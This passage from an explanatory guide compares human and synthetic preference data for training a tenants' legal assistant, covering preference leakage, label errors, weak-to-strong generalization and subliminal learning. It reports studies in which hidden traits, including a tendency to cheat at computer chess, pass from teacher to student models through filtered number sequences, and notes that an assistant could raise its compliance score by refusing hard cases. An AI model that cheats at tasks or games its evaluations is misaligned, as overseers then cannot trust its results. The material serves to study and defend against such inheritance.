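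The study covers only part of what the tenants' team plans to do, since people wrote the prompts and only the labels were new. The models are also old, and the labeller was much larger than the model it helped to train. The labeller's size may matter less than expected, though. When a labeller the same size as the trained model replaced PaLM 2 L, raters preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the large labeller. Lee and colleagues nevertheless advise extreme caution in fields such as medicine and law, where they would treat trained human experts applying strict policies as the gold standard.

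### Gains that come from a better teacher

Developers who use AI feedback usually compare the resulting model with one trained only to imitate demonstrations. If a weak model wrote those demonstrations and a strong model labelled the preferences, the improvement may come mainly from using the strong model, and training on demonstrations from the strong model might have worked as well.

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. Popular open datasets at the time contained demonstrations from GPT-3.5, while developers used the stronger GPT-4 to judge responses. The researchers took about 46,000 prompts from one such dataset and trained two versions of several open models. One version imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then learned from GPT-4's preferences on the rest. The other imitated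 GPT-4's answers to all the prompts and received no preference training. GPT-4 scored both versions on 805 new instructions.

AI feedback improved most models by more than 10 percentage points over imitation of GPT-3.5, but imitating GPT-4 matched or beat AI feedback for every model tested. For Mistral 7B, DPO on GPT-4's preferences added 14.4 points and PPO at most 3.4, while imitation of GPT-4 added about 20. The researchers suspect that a small computing budget limited PPO's gains. When GPT-4 supplied both the demonstrations and the preferences, preference training added little or nothing. The pattern was similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

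Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a simulation in which a model chooses among 100 answers of different quality. The teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. A judge who compares two of the student's answers can identify the better one, but both are usually mediocre, so the student rarely trains on an answer as good as the teacher's. Imitating the teacher produces better answers on average, even though the teacher is not perfect.

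The 20-point gain may be inflated, because GPT-4 was grading a model that had copied GPT-4. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this problem by fine-tuning two base models on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, then using the same three models as judges. Its score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student, the model trained on its answers, exceeds the average of two judges' win rates for that student. If a student wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other judge, the average is 50% and the excess is 10 points, or 20% of the average. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the mean excess was 23.6% with one base model and 27.9% with the other. For GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, so the bias is common but not universal. The bias also grew with the share of synthetic data in the training set.

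Still, Sharma and colleagues' setup gave preference training its own advantage, because GPT-4 used the same instructions to label the training pairs and to score the results. Leakage is also less likely to explain the finding that preference training adds little after good demonstrations, because the models with and without preference training had both learned from GPT-4's answers.

This objection doesn't undermine the Google study's finding that human and AI feedback worked about equally well, because both started from the same model and people judged the outcome. It may help explain why both did so much better than the starting model on summaries. That model had learned to imitate summaries by Reddit users, and after either kind of feedback, raters preferred its summaries to the Reddit users' own about 80% of the time. But a stronger judge isn't always necessary. In another of Lee and colleagues'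 experiments, a model scored the helpfulness of its own answers during reinforcement learning, and raters preferred the result to the original model 66% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their conclusion to human feedback. Comparing answers is less work for people than writing them, but a model may need more computing to compare two long answers than to write a third. It is therefore worth the tenants' team trying to train the model to imitate the judge's answers before paying for 32 votes on every pair. If Qwen-3-32B can write an answer for about the price of one vote, 10,000 demonstrations would cost roughly $3. The team could fine-tune on those first, then see whether preference training adds anything.

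### The same budget

Comparing equal numbers of examples ignores the main attraction of synthetic data, its low price. Banerjee and colleagues compared the two sources at equal cost, using the estimates of $1.30 for a human pair and one or two cents for a synthetic one. They trained three open models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on helpfulness and summarisation. They tested budgets from $100 to $1,000 for both sources, and also a $13,000 budget for human data.

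| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summarisation pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $200 | 153 | about 19,600 | about 10,300 |
| $300 | 230 | about 29,400 | about 15,500 |
| $400 | 307 | about 39,200 | about 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

The researchers trained each combination twice, with different random samples of the data. They measured win rate, the share of 2,048 test prompts on which gpt-oss-20b judged the model's response better than the preferred response in an existing human dataset. The two runs gave similar curves and ranked the sources in the same order.

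| Training data | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, $100 to $1,000 | Most of the gain came within a few hundred dollars. Llama and Qwen then levelled off, and Olmo got worse. | Most of the gain came within $100, followed by a plateau or slight decline. |
| Human, $100 to $1,000 | Models trained on HelpSteer3, the best human source, stayed close to the untrained baseline. | Olmo and Llama stayed near zero, and Qwen fell below its untrained level. |
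| Human, $13,000 | Llama and Qwen passed their best synthetic result. Olmo did not. | All three improved but stayed below their best synthetic result. |

At budgets of $1,000 or less, human data never outperformed synthetic data. On helpfulness, it overtook synthetic data for two models somewhere between 769 pairs (about $1,000) and 10,000 pairs ($13,000), but the researchers tested no sizes in between. Catching up on helpfulness therefore cost at most $13,000 for those two models, and possibly much less.

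The exact price of a human label matters little at the low end. Even at $0.40 per comparison, close to the lowest estimate for the crowdworkers' data, $400 would buy only 1,000 human pairs, not many more than the 769 that left the models close to their baseline.

On summarisation, synthetic data probably had an advantage even at equal numbers of pairs, unlike in the Google study, so price doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. $200 buys about 10,300 synthetic pairs, almost the same number as in the largest human set common to all three models, and the synthetic-trained models had made most of their gains by that point. The results probably differ from Google's because Lee and colleagues changed only the labels, while here the posts and summaries differed too. The human dataset dates from 2020, and a newer model may have written better summaries.

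### More data, worse models

Training on small human datasets made Qwen-2.5-7B's summaries noticeably worse. Unlike the other two models, Qwen could already summarise fairly well before training. Banerjee and colleagues added several larger human datasets for this model to see how much data it took for the summaries to recover.

| Human pairs | Cost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0.41 |
| 76 | $100 | 0.33 |
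| 230 | $300 | 0.20 |
| 769 | $1,000 | 0.28 |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 0.31 |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 0.52 |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 0.53 |

A small dataset may disrupt a skill the model already has before there is enough data to improve it. If an assistant gets worse after training on 200 human examples, a team therefore can't conclude that 10,000 would fail. It also can't assume that a small, carefully labelled dataset is harmless.

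Too much synthetic data could also do harm. At the $1,000 tier, Olmo's helpfulness win rate fell from 0.876 to 0.794, while the share of its responses that stopped before finishing their last sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. In the models trained on synthetic data, whenever the win rate changed by more than a point, this share moved in the opposite direction. The tenants' team can easily count unfinished responses after each round of training and run a full evaluation if the share jumps. The researchers advise against relying on the count alone, because a steady share doesn't prove that further training is safe.

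The choice of human dataset made a large difference too. In the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, a Reddit comment counts as better if it outscored an earlier comment on the same post. All three models scored lower on helpfulness after training on this dataset than before. Banerjee and colleagues restricted the data to four question-and-answer forums, kept only pairs with a clear difference in score and took one pair per post, but the results were still worse than with HelpSteer3.

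They blame the preference signal, since Reddit votes also reward jokes and visibility, though they mention that forum comments are poor examples of how an assistant should answer. Lee and colleagues tried the same dataset in 2023 and found no meaningful improvement from either human or AI feedback after correcting for length. The AI labels replaced the Reddit votes and still didn't help, so the comments themselves are probably part of the problem, because relabelling can't fix a pair in which neither response is the kind of answer the assistant should give.

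### Mixing the two sources

Banerjee and colleagues mixed human and synthetic data on a budget of $13,000, spending between 95% and 99% of it on human pairs. In nearly every case, the mixture did worse on average than the better of the two pure sources, and sometimes it did worse than both. Llama's summarisation win rate was 0.72 with its best synthetic dataset, 0.59 with human data, and 0.52 to 0.56 with the mixtures. The closest to an exception was Qwen on helpfulness, where single runs at two of the splits slightly beat the best human result, though the averages did not.

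The Llama result is especially surprising at the 99% split, where the model trained on about 9,900 human pairs and 6,700 synthetic ones. It had almost all the data from the human-only run, plus thousands of pairs from the source that worked better, yet it did worse than the human-only run. The two sources may have taught conflicting habits. Summaries from the mixed models averaged 37 tokens, shorter than those after either synthetic training (92) or human training (213).

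Lee and colleagues also found no benefit from training a reward model on human and AI labels together. Raters preferred summaries from the model trained with this reward model to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 74% when the reward model used human labels alone. The difference was not significant.

Neither experiment targeted particular items for human labelling. The better results in *Hybrid Preferences* came from sending particular items to people, and Banerjee and colleagues suggest small amounts of targeted human data as a next step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes related recent work that combines many biased AI labels with a few careful human ones and proves conditions for recovering human preferences. For the tenants' team, it still makes sense to have lawyers correct doubtful pairs in the synthetic dataset, but probably not to add an unrelated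 human dataset to the same training run.

### Problems with the equal-budget comparison

This experiment probably understates what synthetic data can do, since a generator stronger than the 8-billion-parameter one could raise the level at which the gains stop. The training settings may also have held back the human data. Banerjee and colleagues used two passes over the data in batches of 16 throughout. With 76 human pairs, the model gets about ten updates in supervised fine-tuning and another ten in DPO, compared with more than 1,200 in each stage for the synthetic helpfulness pairs that cost the same. Some of the small human datasets may have failed because the models had barely trained on them. More passes could have helped, or they could have made the models memorise the examples.

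All the results also come from fine-tuning with a small set of add-on weights. The researchers don't claim that their findings hold for full fine-tuning or much larger models.

The human datasets were collected for other projects, whereas the synthetic data was made to resemble the test. The researchers gave the generator a sample conversation from Anthropic's human dataset, which also supplied the helpfulness test prompts, and filtered the output to match that dataset's lengths. HelpSteer3 was not tailored in this way, and its examples are much longer. Similarity to the test can't fully explain the results, because the researchers report that Anthropic's own human data, an even closer match, did worse than HelpSteer3. That report conflicts with the paper's appendix, which describes the Anthropic data as used only for evaluation and as a template. A team that commissions human labels for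 its own specification would have data that matches its task, and might do better than these results suggest.

The summarisation test also rewarded brevity. The judge's instructions required summaries to be concise and well formatted before coverage counted, so a summary longer than the post should lose to a shorter, well-formatted one that covered less. The labelling judge had similar instructions to prefer concise summaries, but the people who labelled the older dataset did not use them. The models trained on synthetic data wrote summaries less than half as long as those from the models trained on human data, which could explain some of their lead. Brevity can't explain all of it, because the models trained on mixed data wrote the shortest summaries and still lost to the models trained on synthetic data.

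Scoring the outcome with a model could favour synthetic data in other ways. The generator, the labelling judge and the evaluation judge came from three different model families, which avoids the most obvious form of preference leakage. But Li and colleagues also count two models as related if one was trained on the other's output, and developers rarely disclose enough about their training data to rule this out. Two models can also favour similar phrasing without any such link.

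Banerjee and colleagues defend the judge with a check on 50 comparisons per task, in which it agreed with people about as often as the people agreed with each other. This supports the judge's overall quality but provides little evidence about favouritism, because each comparison set one trained model against a reference response, and the paper doesn't report agreement separately for each training source. If 25 of the 50 comparisons came from each source, an agreement rate of 75% for one source would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way, more than the 13-point gap between Llama's best synthetic and human results on summarisation. A more direct check would show people one answer from each trained model, as the Google study did.

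The finding that a few hundred dollars' worth of synthetic data beats the same amount spent on human data is fairly secure, because the human datasets were tiny and the gap was large for every model. The ranking at $13,000 is much less secure, because the differences were smaller and nobody has tested the judge for bias toward either source.

### Helpfulness and a narrow specification

The tenants' team cares more about whether an assistant follows its specification than about whether people prefer it. Suppose 40% of its test prompts concern individual cases. Assistant A refers all of them, as version 1 of the specification requires, while assistant B gives an opinion on every one. If judges prefer the opinion 80% of the time and split evenly on the other prompts, B wins 62% of comparisons overall (0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50%), even though it breaks the most important rule every time that rule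 applies.

Model judges can also miss qualities that are important in a specification. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered a model's responses and measured how much its score fell on a popular benchmark scored by a model judge. Changing one important fact in each response lowered the score by 13%, while making the tone sarcastic lowered it by 96%. Across a range of post-trained models, they found that judges' preferences did not correlate with results on tests of safety, knowledge or instruction-following.

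*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025), by contrast, found that scores on IFEval, which tests whether models obey formatting instructions, closely matched a ranking based on human votes and corrected for style. The results may differ because stronger models tend to be better at most things, so a broad ranking can predict instruction-following reasonably well. The tenants' team is choosing between versions of one model, which differ little in general ability.

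Studies show that models can be uneven in how well they follow published specifications. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) split the specifications of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into individual statements, generated 20 test prompts for each and had models judge the responses. When a developer's own model both answered and judged, the responses followed that developer's specification 82% of the time for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google.

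The averages hid large differences between rules. Anthropic's models followed OpenAI's specification better overall than OpenAI's own models did, but they did badly on its rule that refusals should include a short apology and no preaching. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's specification but scored lower on regulated advice, the category closest to the tenants' assistant. With only 20 prompts per statement, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 points, so small differences on a single rule could be due to chance.

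Some models scored low because of how the specification was worded. One of OpenAI's rules requires the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. The judges failed models for explaining how to perform CPR, even though doing so could save a life. A team that finds its assistant breaking a rule should read some of the failures before it buys more training data, because the problem may be the rule.

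The models in that study are now old. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026), a workshop paper from Confidential Core AI, used a harsher test, with four prompts per rule that ranged from a direct request to adversarial pressure. It reports that GPT-4o failed 70.7% of the strict rules that applied to it in OpenAI's specification, while two Claude models failed 0% and 9.1% of those in Anthropic's. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its result does not fairly represent OpenAI's current models. The main judge was also a Claude model, but rescoring with judges from two other companies did not change the models' ranking.

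The rescoring did change the scores themselves, moving one model's overall compliance by as much as 0.22 between judges, when the range across models was only 0.55 to 0.88. A claim that an assistant is "85% compliant" therefore means little unless the judge is named, although the same judge can still be useful for ranking two versions. Rhodes and Singer also found no clear sign that models follow their own developer's specification better than other models do, after adjusting for each document's difficulty. If that holds up, a good score on a specification may come more from a model's general training than from data written for that specification.

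Their compliance score leaves out prompts that the model declines to answer, so the tenants' assistant could raise its score by refusing the hard cases. Version 1 makes this worse, because a referral is correct for individual cases but looks much like a refusal in response to any other question.

None of these audits compares human with synthetic training data. OpenAI did include a human-data baseline when it tested its rule-based rewards for safety. Banerjee and colleagues measured only general helpfulness and summarisation, so their results don't show which source would better teach a rule about referrals. A narrow rule might need far fewer examples than general helpfulness does, which would make human annotation more practical. At $6 to $15 per pair, a budget of $13,000 buys only about 870 to 2,170 pairs from lawyers. That would probably be too few to improve an assistant in general, but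 it might be enough to teach one distinction.

In a small trial, the team could train three versions of the assistant from the same base model, one on demonstrations from the judge, one on synthetic pairs and one on a modest set of pairs labelled by lawyers. Two lawyers would then read the answers to 300 new prompts without knowing which version wrote them. They should count opinions on individual cases separately from unnecessary referrals, because reducing one may increase the other, which a single score could hide. If one version gets 90% of the answers right and another 85%, the margin of error on the difference is about 5 points, so 300 prompts are only just enough to detect it. If the versions are closer than that, the team can reasonably choose the cheapest.

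## Testing for errors taken over from the generator

The blind trial shows the tenants' team which version of the assistant makes the fewest mistakes, but not where the mistakes come from. Suppose the version trained on synthetic pairs often gives an opinion when a tenant asks about a friend's deposit. Relabelling the pairs would fix this if the judge mislabelled them, but not if the generator wrote two bad answers to each prompt or the base model already had the fault.

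### Inherited and amplified errors

A student model's teacher is the model that wrote its training responses or only labelled them. The student inherits an error if it makes the same mistake as its teacher, and amplifies the error if it makes that mistake more often or in a stronger form than the teacher does.

To tell these apart, the team needs three error rates for the same kind of question: the rate in the training data (t), the student's rate (s), and the rate of a control student (c) that had the same training on data without the error. The share of the error that gets through is then:

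pass-through = (s − c) / (t − c)

Suppose the judge mislabels 30% of the pairs about friends, and the control student gets 10% of such questions wrong. If the student gets 24% wrong, the pass-through is (24 − 10)/(30 − 10), or 0.7, so the student has inherited most of the judge's error. If it gets 45% wrong, the pass-through is 1.75, so it has amplified the error. Without the control, the team would also blame the judge for the 10% that the model gets wrong anyway.

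Two models can also have the same error rate but make their mistakes on different questions, so the team should check how much the mistakes overlap. If the judge is right on 80% of two-way questions, a perfect student would agree with it 80% of the time. A student that agrees with it 88% of the time must make the same mistake as the judge on at least 8% of the questions. Some of those will be hard questions that most models get wrong, so the control student's overlap with the judge is the right baseline too.

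### Random and systematic label errors

Whether a student picks up an error depends largely on whether the error has a pattern. Write each label as +1 if it favours the first answer and −1 if it favours the second, and suppose that correct labels for some kind of pair average m. If a random share e of the labels is wrong, the average becomes:

(1 − e) × m − e × m = (1 − 2e) × m

At an error rate of e, the signal shrinks to 1 − 2e times its original size, while individual labels scatter about as much as before. Random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so the team needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to get an equally clear signal. That is 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%, while at 50% the labels contain no information.

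A team can estimate how many extra labels random annotator errors require without knowing the correct labels. If two annotators make independent random errors at the same rate e, they agree on a share a = (1 − e)² + e² of the items, so (1 − 2e)² = 2a − 1. The number of labels needed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)². InstructGPT's labellers agreed about 73% of the time. If all their disagreement was random error, each was wrong on about 16% of comparisons, and OpenAI needed about 2.2 times as many labels as it would have with perfect annotators.

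More labels don't help with a systematic error. Suppose 500 of the tenants' 10,000 pairs concern friends, and the judge prefers the wrong answer in 90% of them. Then 450 labels, or 4.5% of the dataset, are wrong. If these errors were scattered at random, they would do about as much harm as losing 17% of the labels. But because they all fall on one kind of question, they teach the assistant that it may give opinions on friends' cases, and a dataset ten times as large would teach it the same thing more firmly.

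### Testing the rule of thumb

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy and model labels are biased, though he doesn't cite an experiment that tests it. He warns that a judge's biases can have "tricky, unintended second-order effects" on the trained model.

The figures from Banerjee and colleagues give some support to the point about noise. Single votes from their labelling judge matched its majority vote often enough that any two votes would agree at least 85% of the time on helpfulness and 79% on summarisation, compared with 80% and 60% for two people. The gap on helpfulness is small, and the human samples were small too. Two people may also disagree because they have different but stable preferences, which isn't noise in the usual sense.

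The argument about bias is less convincing, because crowdworkers have made systematic mistakes too, such as rewarding evasive answers. It is better to treat human labels as noisy and possibly biased, and to measure both the noise and the bias.

To measure noise and bias, the team could have five lawyers and five runs of the judge each label the same 100 pairs, for which it already has settled answers. Noise is how often a single label differs from its group's majority label. Bias is how often that majority label is wrong, and the evidence for it is stronger if the mistakes fall on one kind of question. The lawyers' labels would cost $3,000 to $7,500, so this makes sense only for a team that expects to commission many more.

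### Biases that judges pass on

The best-known biases of model judges are preferences for long answers and for their own text. AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark scored by a model, was redesigned to reduce the effect of length. People may also prefer long answers, so the Google researchers who compared human and AI feedback corrected their win rates for length. Before training, the tenants' team can compare the average length of its chosen and rejected answers. If the chosen ones are much longer, the assistant will probably learn to write at length, whether people or a model labelled the data.

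A judge that prefers its own text can also prefer text from students trained on its outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li and colleagues used Mistral 7B students and varied how closely the judge was related to the generator. The scores use the same measure as before, where zero means no favouritism.

| How the judge is related to the generator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator had learned from the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
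| Generator had learned from the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a model trained on the judge's answers wrote the data for the final student. This extra step barely reduced the bias, so teams can't remove it by putting a small open model between a commercial model and their own assistant.

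When asked to identify their students' writing, the judges did about as well as guessing or worse. But a small classifier correctly identified a student's teacher, out of three, 82.4% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutral formatting lowered it to 9.8% and different wording to 11.2%. The students had evidently inherited habits of presentation that the related judges then rewarded.

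Leakage was much weaker with preference training, at 5.2% for students trained with DPO. But the generators in that experiment only labelled pairs of responses, so the lower score may have more to do with the lack of generator-written text than with the training method. The tenants' team plans to fine-tune on the chosen responses before running DPO, so it should expect the stronger leakage.

A student model can also learn its teacher's style without acquiring the teacher's knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated these models as competitive with ChatGPT, but on tasks that the training data barely covered, the training closed little of the gap between the base models and ChatGPT. Models have improved greatly since then, but the result is still a good reason to check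 facts separately from general quality. A tenants' assistant could easily learn the confident tone of a good legal answer and still get the law wrong.

A team that has to use a related judge can correct its scores. Li and colleagues used human-labelled comparisons to measure how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred a related student than it wrongly preferred another model. Adjusting the scores with a separate calibration set cut this difference from 17.8 to 7.3, while changing the judge's prompt slightly increased it.

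### How training can enlarge a small bias

Imitation tends to reproduce a bias at roughly its original strength, but preference training can make it much stronger. Suppose a judge sees pairs of answers that are equally good except that one sounds more confident, and it picks the confident one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The best possible model under the usual penalty multiplies the probability of each response by e^(reward/β), so for a judge that picks the confident answer with probability p:

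odds of a confident answer after training = odds before training × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

With β at 0.1, a common setting for DPO, the exponent is 10. The table shows the result for a model that initially gives confident and cautious answers equally often.

| Judge picks the confident answer | Confident answers after training, β = 0.5 | Confident answers after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 54% | 69% |
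| 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 69% | 98% |

These figures describe the theoretical optimum, which real training may not reach, and other differences between the answers also matter. Still, they show why a bias that looks harmless in the labels can dominate the assistant's behaviour. In a sample of 100 pairs, a judge that picks the confident answer 55 times is indistinguishable from an unbiased one. A higher β limits the effect but also limits how much the assistant learns from the correct labels.

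Something similar can happen without preference training if the software that runs the assistant always picks the most probable answer. If 60% of the demonstrations about friends contain an opinion, a student that imitates them faithfully will give an opinion every time, while if only 40% do, it will never give one. This can therefore also remove an error that appears in a minority of examples.

### Students that outperform their supervisors

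Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that students can become more accurate than the models that labelled their data. They fine-tuned small models on correct labels, had them label new examples, and trained much larger models from the GPT-4 family on those flawed labels. They wanted to study how people might one day supervise models more capable than themselves, so they used the small models to stand in for the people.

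They measure the share of the performance gap that the student recovers. For example, the small model might score 60%, and the large model 90% when trained on correct labels. If the large model scores 75% when trained on the small model's labels, it has recovered half the gap. This share equals one minus the pass-through if the control student is trained on correct labels.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered by ordinary fine-tuning |
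|---|---|
| 22 language classification datasets | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the two models were closer in size |
| Predicting people's preferences between ChatGPT responses | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

In the last task, which is the closest to what the tenants' team is doing, about 90% of the supervisor's shortfall passed to the student. The students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some of their mistakes.

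Larger students copied fewer of the generator's errors. Burns and colleagues suggest that pre-trained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited data. Their early experiments also suggest that students do better when the errors are hard to imitate. This fits the distinction between random and systematic errors. A misread rule, such as "a friend's case is not an individual case", is simple and consistent, so it is probably among the easiest errors to learn.

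On the language tasks, the researchers also reduced the copying by adding a term to the training loss that reinforced the student's own confident predictions, even when these contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the median share recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method helped less, or even did harm, when the two models were close in size, and no method worked on every task.

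Stopping training earlier also helped. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once, as it began to fit the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on language tasks and 5 points more on preferences. Burns and colleagues don't count this as a real solution, because finding that moment requires correct labels, which nobody would have for tasks beyond human ability. The tenants' team, however, has some correct labels in its gold set and can use part of it to decide when to stop.

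*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) points to the same limits in theory. It derives bounds on the student's error and concludes that the supervisor must be accurate and well calibrated (its confidence matches how often it is right), and that the student must not train on the supervisor's labels for too long. Neither paper covers the tenants' situation, where the labelling judge is larger than the student. If smaller students copy more mistakes, as the 2023 results suggest, the assistant may be worse at ignoring the judge's errors than GPT-4 was at ignoring those of a much weaker model.

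### Subliminal learning

Anyone who reads enough of the data can see the errors described so far. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported a kind of inheritance that no reader could find, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher model receives a system prompt saying that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time, then continues sequences of random numbers. A filter removes every response that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. A student model trains on the remaining sequences without the cat prompt, and the researchers then ask it for its favourite animal. It often names the cat far more than it did before training.

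Cloud and colleagues found a strong and consistent effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, the effect appeared for only a few animals. It did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models.

They also offered a theoretical explanation for the role of the shared base model. Let Δ be the small change in the teacher's parameters that gave it the trait, and let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the number prompts respond to small parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about JΔ. A student that starts from the original model and takes one small training step of size η towards those outputs changes its own parameters by η × JᵀJΔ, if the loss is the squared difference. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is:

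Δᵀ(η × JᵀJΔ) = η × |JΔ|²

This can't be negative. Unless the trait leaves the number outputs unchanged, the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, and so towards the trait. The argument fails for a student with different starting parameters, because its J is different and Δ no longer leads from the student to the teacher. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses a similar single step and shows how a student can improve at a task without seeing any labels for it. Both arguments concern small steps under ideal conditions, so they give little indication of how strong the effect will be.

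More consequential traits can also pass this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a different Qwen model as both teacher and student for each experiment in the table.

| Trait | Training data | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters correctly | 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions | 97.6% | 44.1% | 26.6% (control student) |
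| Answers in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | 90,000 number sequences | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0% (prompts with men's names) |
| Tries to cheat at computer chess | 100,000 number sequences | Nearly 100% | 58.3% | 10.9% (untrained model) |

Each student acquired only part of its teacher's trait, roughly a quarter in the first two experiments and a half in the third. The first experiment is closest to ordinary practice, because the student learned from normal text. In the other two, the student saw the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible next tokens at each position, which a team that buys text from a commercial model may not have. When the researchers used only the text, they needed a dataset 50 times as large to pass on the French habit, which peaked at 17%. The letter-counting ability did not pass to a student from another model family, Nvidia's Nemotron, which scored 9.5%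 against 9.3% for its control.

The strength of the effect depends heavily on the training set-up. Nief and colleagues found that preferences passed most strongly when they used LoRA, a common way of training add-on weights, with an add-on of moderate size. Preferences did not pass at all when they trained all of the model's weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt used in testing. One student trained under a system prompt calling it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals under that prompt, but in only 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. A team could therefore miss an inherited trait by testing the assistant under a different prompt from the one used in training.

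*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) challenges the claim that LoRA is responsible for subliminal learning, because the researchers found the effect in a 160-million-parameter model after training all its weights. They also found transfer between different models. Their main test counts students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student.

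| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

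The effect can therefore occur without a shared base model, but it is usually much weaker. These models are very small by current standards, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to harm the student's general language ability. When the student instead learned from the teacher's probabilities on text the student had written, the preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models.

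### What filtering can remove

A keyword filter can remove explicit statements of a trait, but not a statistical trace of it. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. The random numbers still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models, so the trace takes different forms in different models.

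Some interventions work in the laboratory. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), earlier studies found that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the responses destroys the signal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a method that excludes from training the few tokens that a teacher with the trait and one without it would predict differently. This method requires a version of the teacher without the trait, so it only works for traits the team already knows about.

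Ordinary text may be harder to clean than numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the prompts cover many subjects, as they do in most training sets. However, Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established how much this matters in real products.

The generator's own training data can also reach the student. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted an open model with only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model often produced near-copies of its post-training examples. Comparing the text character by character missed at least nine in ten of these copies because small details, such as the numbers in a question, had changed. A generator that learned from old labelling mistakes could therefore pass them on to the tenants' assistant.

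For the tenants' team, the most practical precaution is to choose a generator from a different model family than the student. This conflicts with the finding that small student models often learn more from a closely related generator. If the team chooses a related generator anyway, it should at least make sure the generator has no unwanted behaviours.

### A test for the tenants' assistant

The team can start by auditing the generator and the judge, because mistakes found there are easy to fix. The generator answers the gold-set prompts with and without the specification in its prompt, and the lawyers mark both sets of answers rule by rule. The answers given without the specification show habits that it may be suppressing. A clean audit is reassuring but not conclusive. Tang and colleagues gave teachers the same preference through differently arranged documents, and among teachers that were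 about equally biased, some passed on much less of the preference than others.

Next, the team gives the same prompts to two generators from different families and trains a student on each one's data, starting from the same base model. If only one student gives opinions on friends' cases, its generator is the likely source. If both do, the fault may lie in the base model, the judge or the prompts. Training a control student on pairs that the lawyers have corrected can help to narrow down the cause. The team should generate each dataset about three times, because a single run can be misleading. The three students behind the 23.5% average for the French habit ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%, and Nief and colleagues found that generating new data changed the results much more than repeating the training on the same data.

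The lawyers then read the students' answers without knowing which generator each student learned from, and a judge from a third model family scores the same answers. All the tests should use the system prompt that the assistant will have when deployed. If a judge related to one generator rates that generator's student much higher than the lawyers and the unrelated judge do, the team can attribute the difference to leakage and ignore the related judge's scores.

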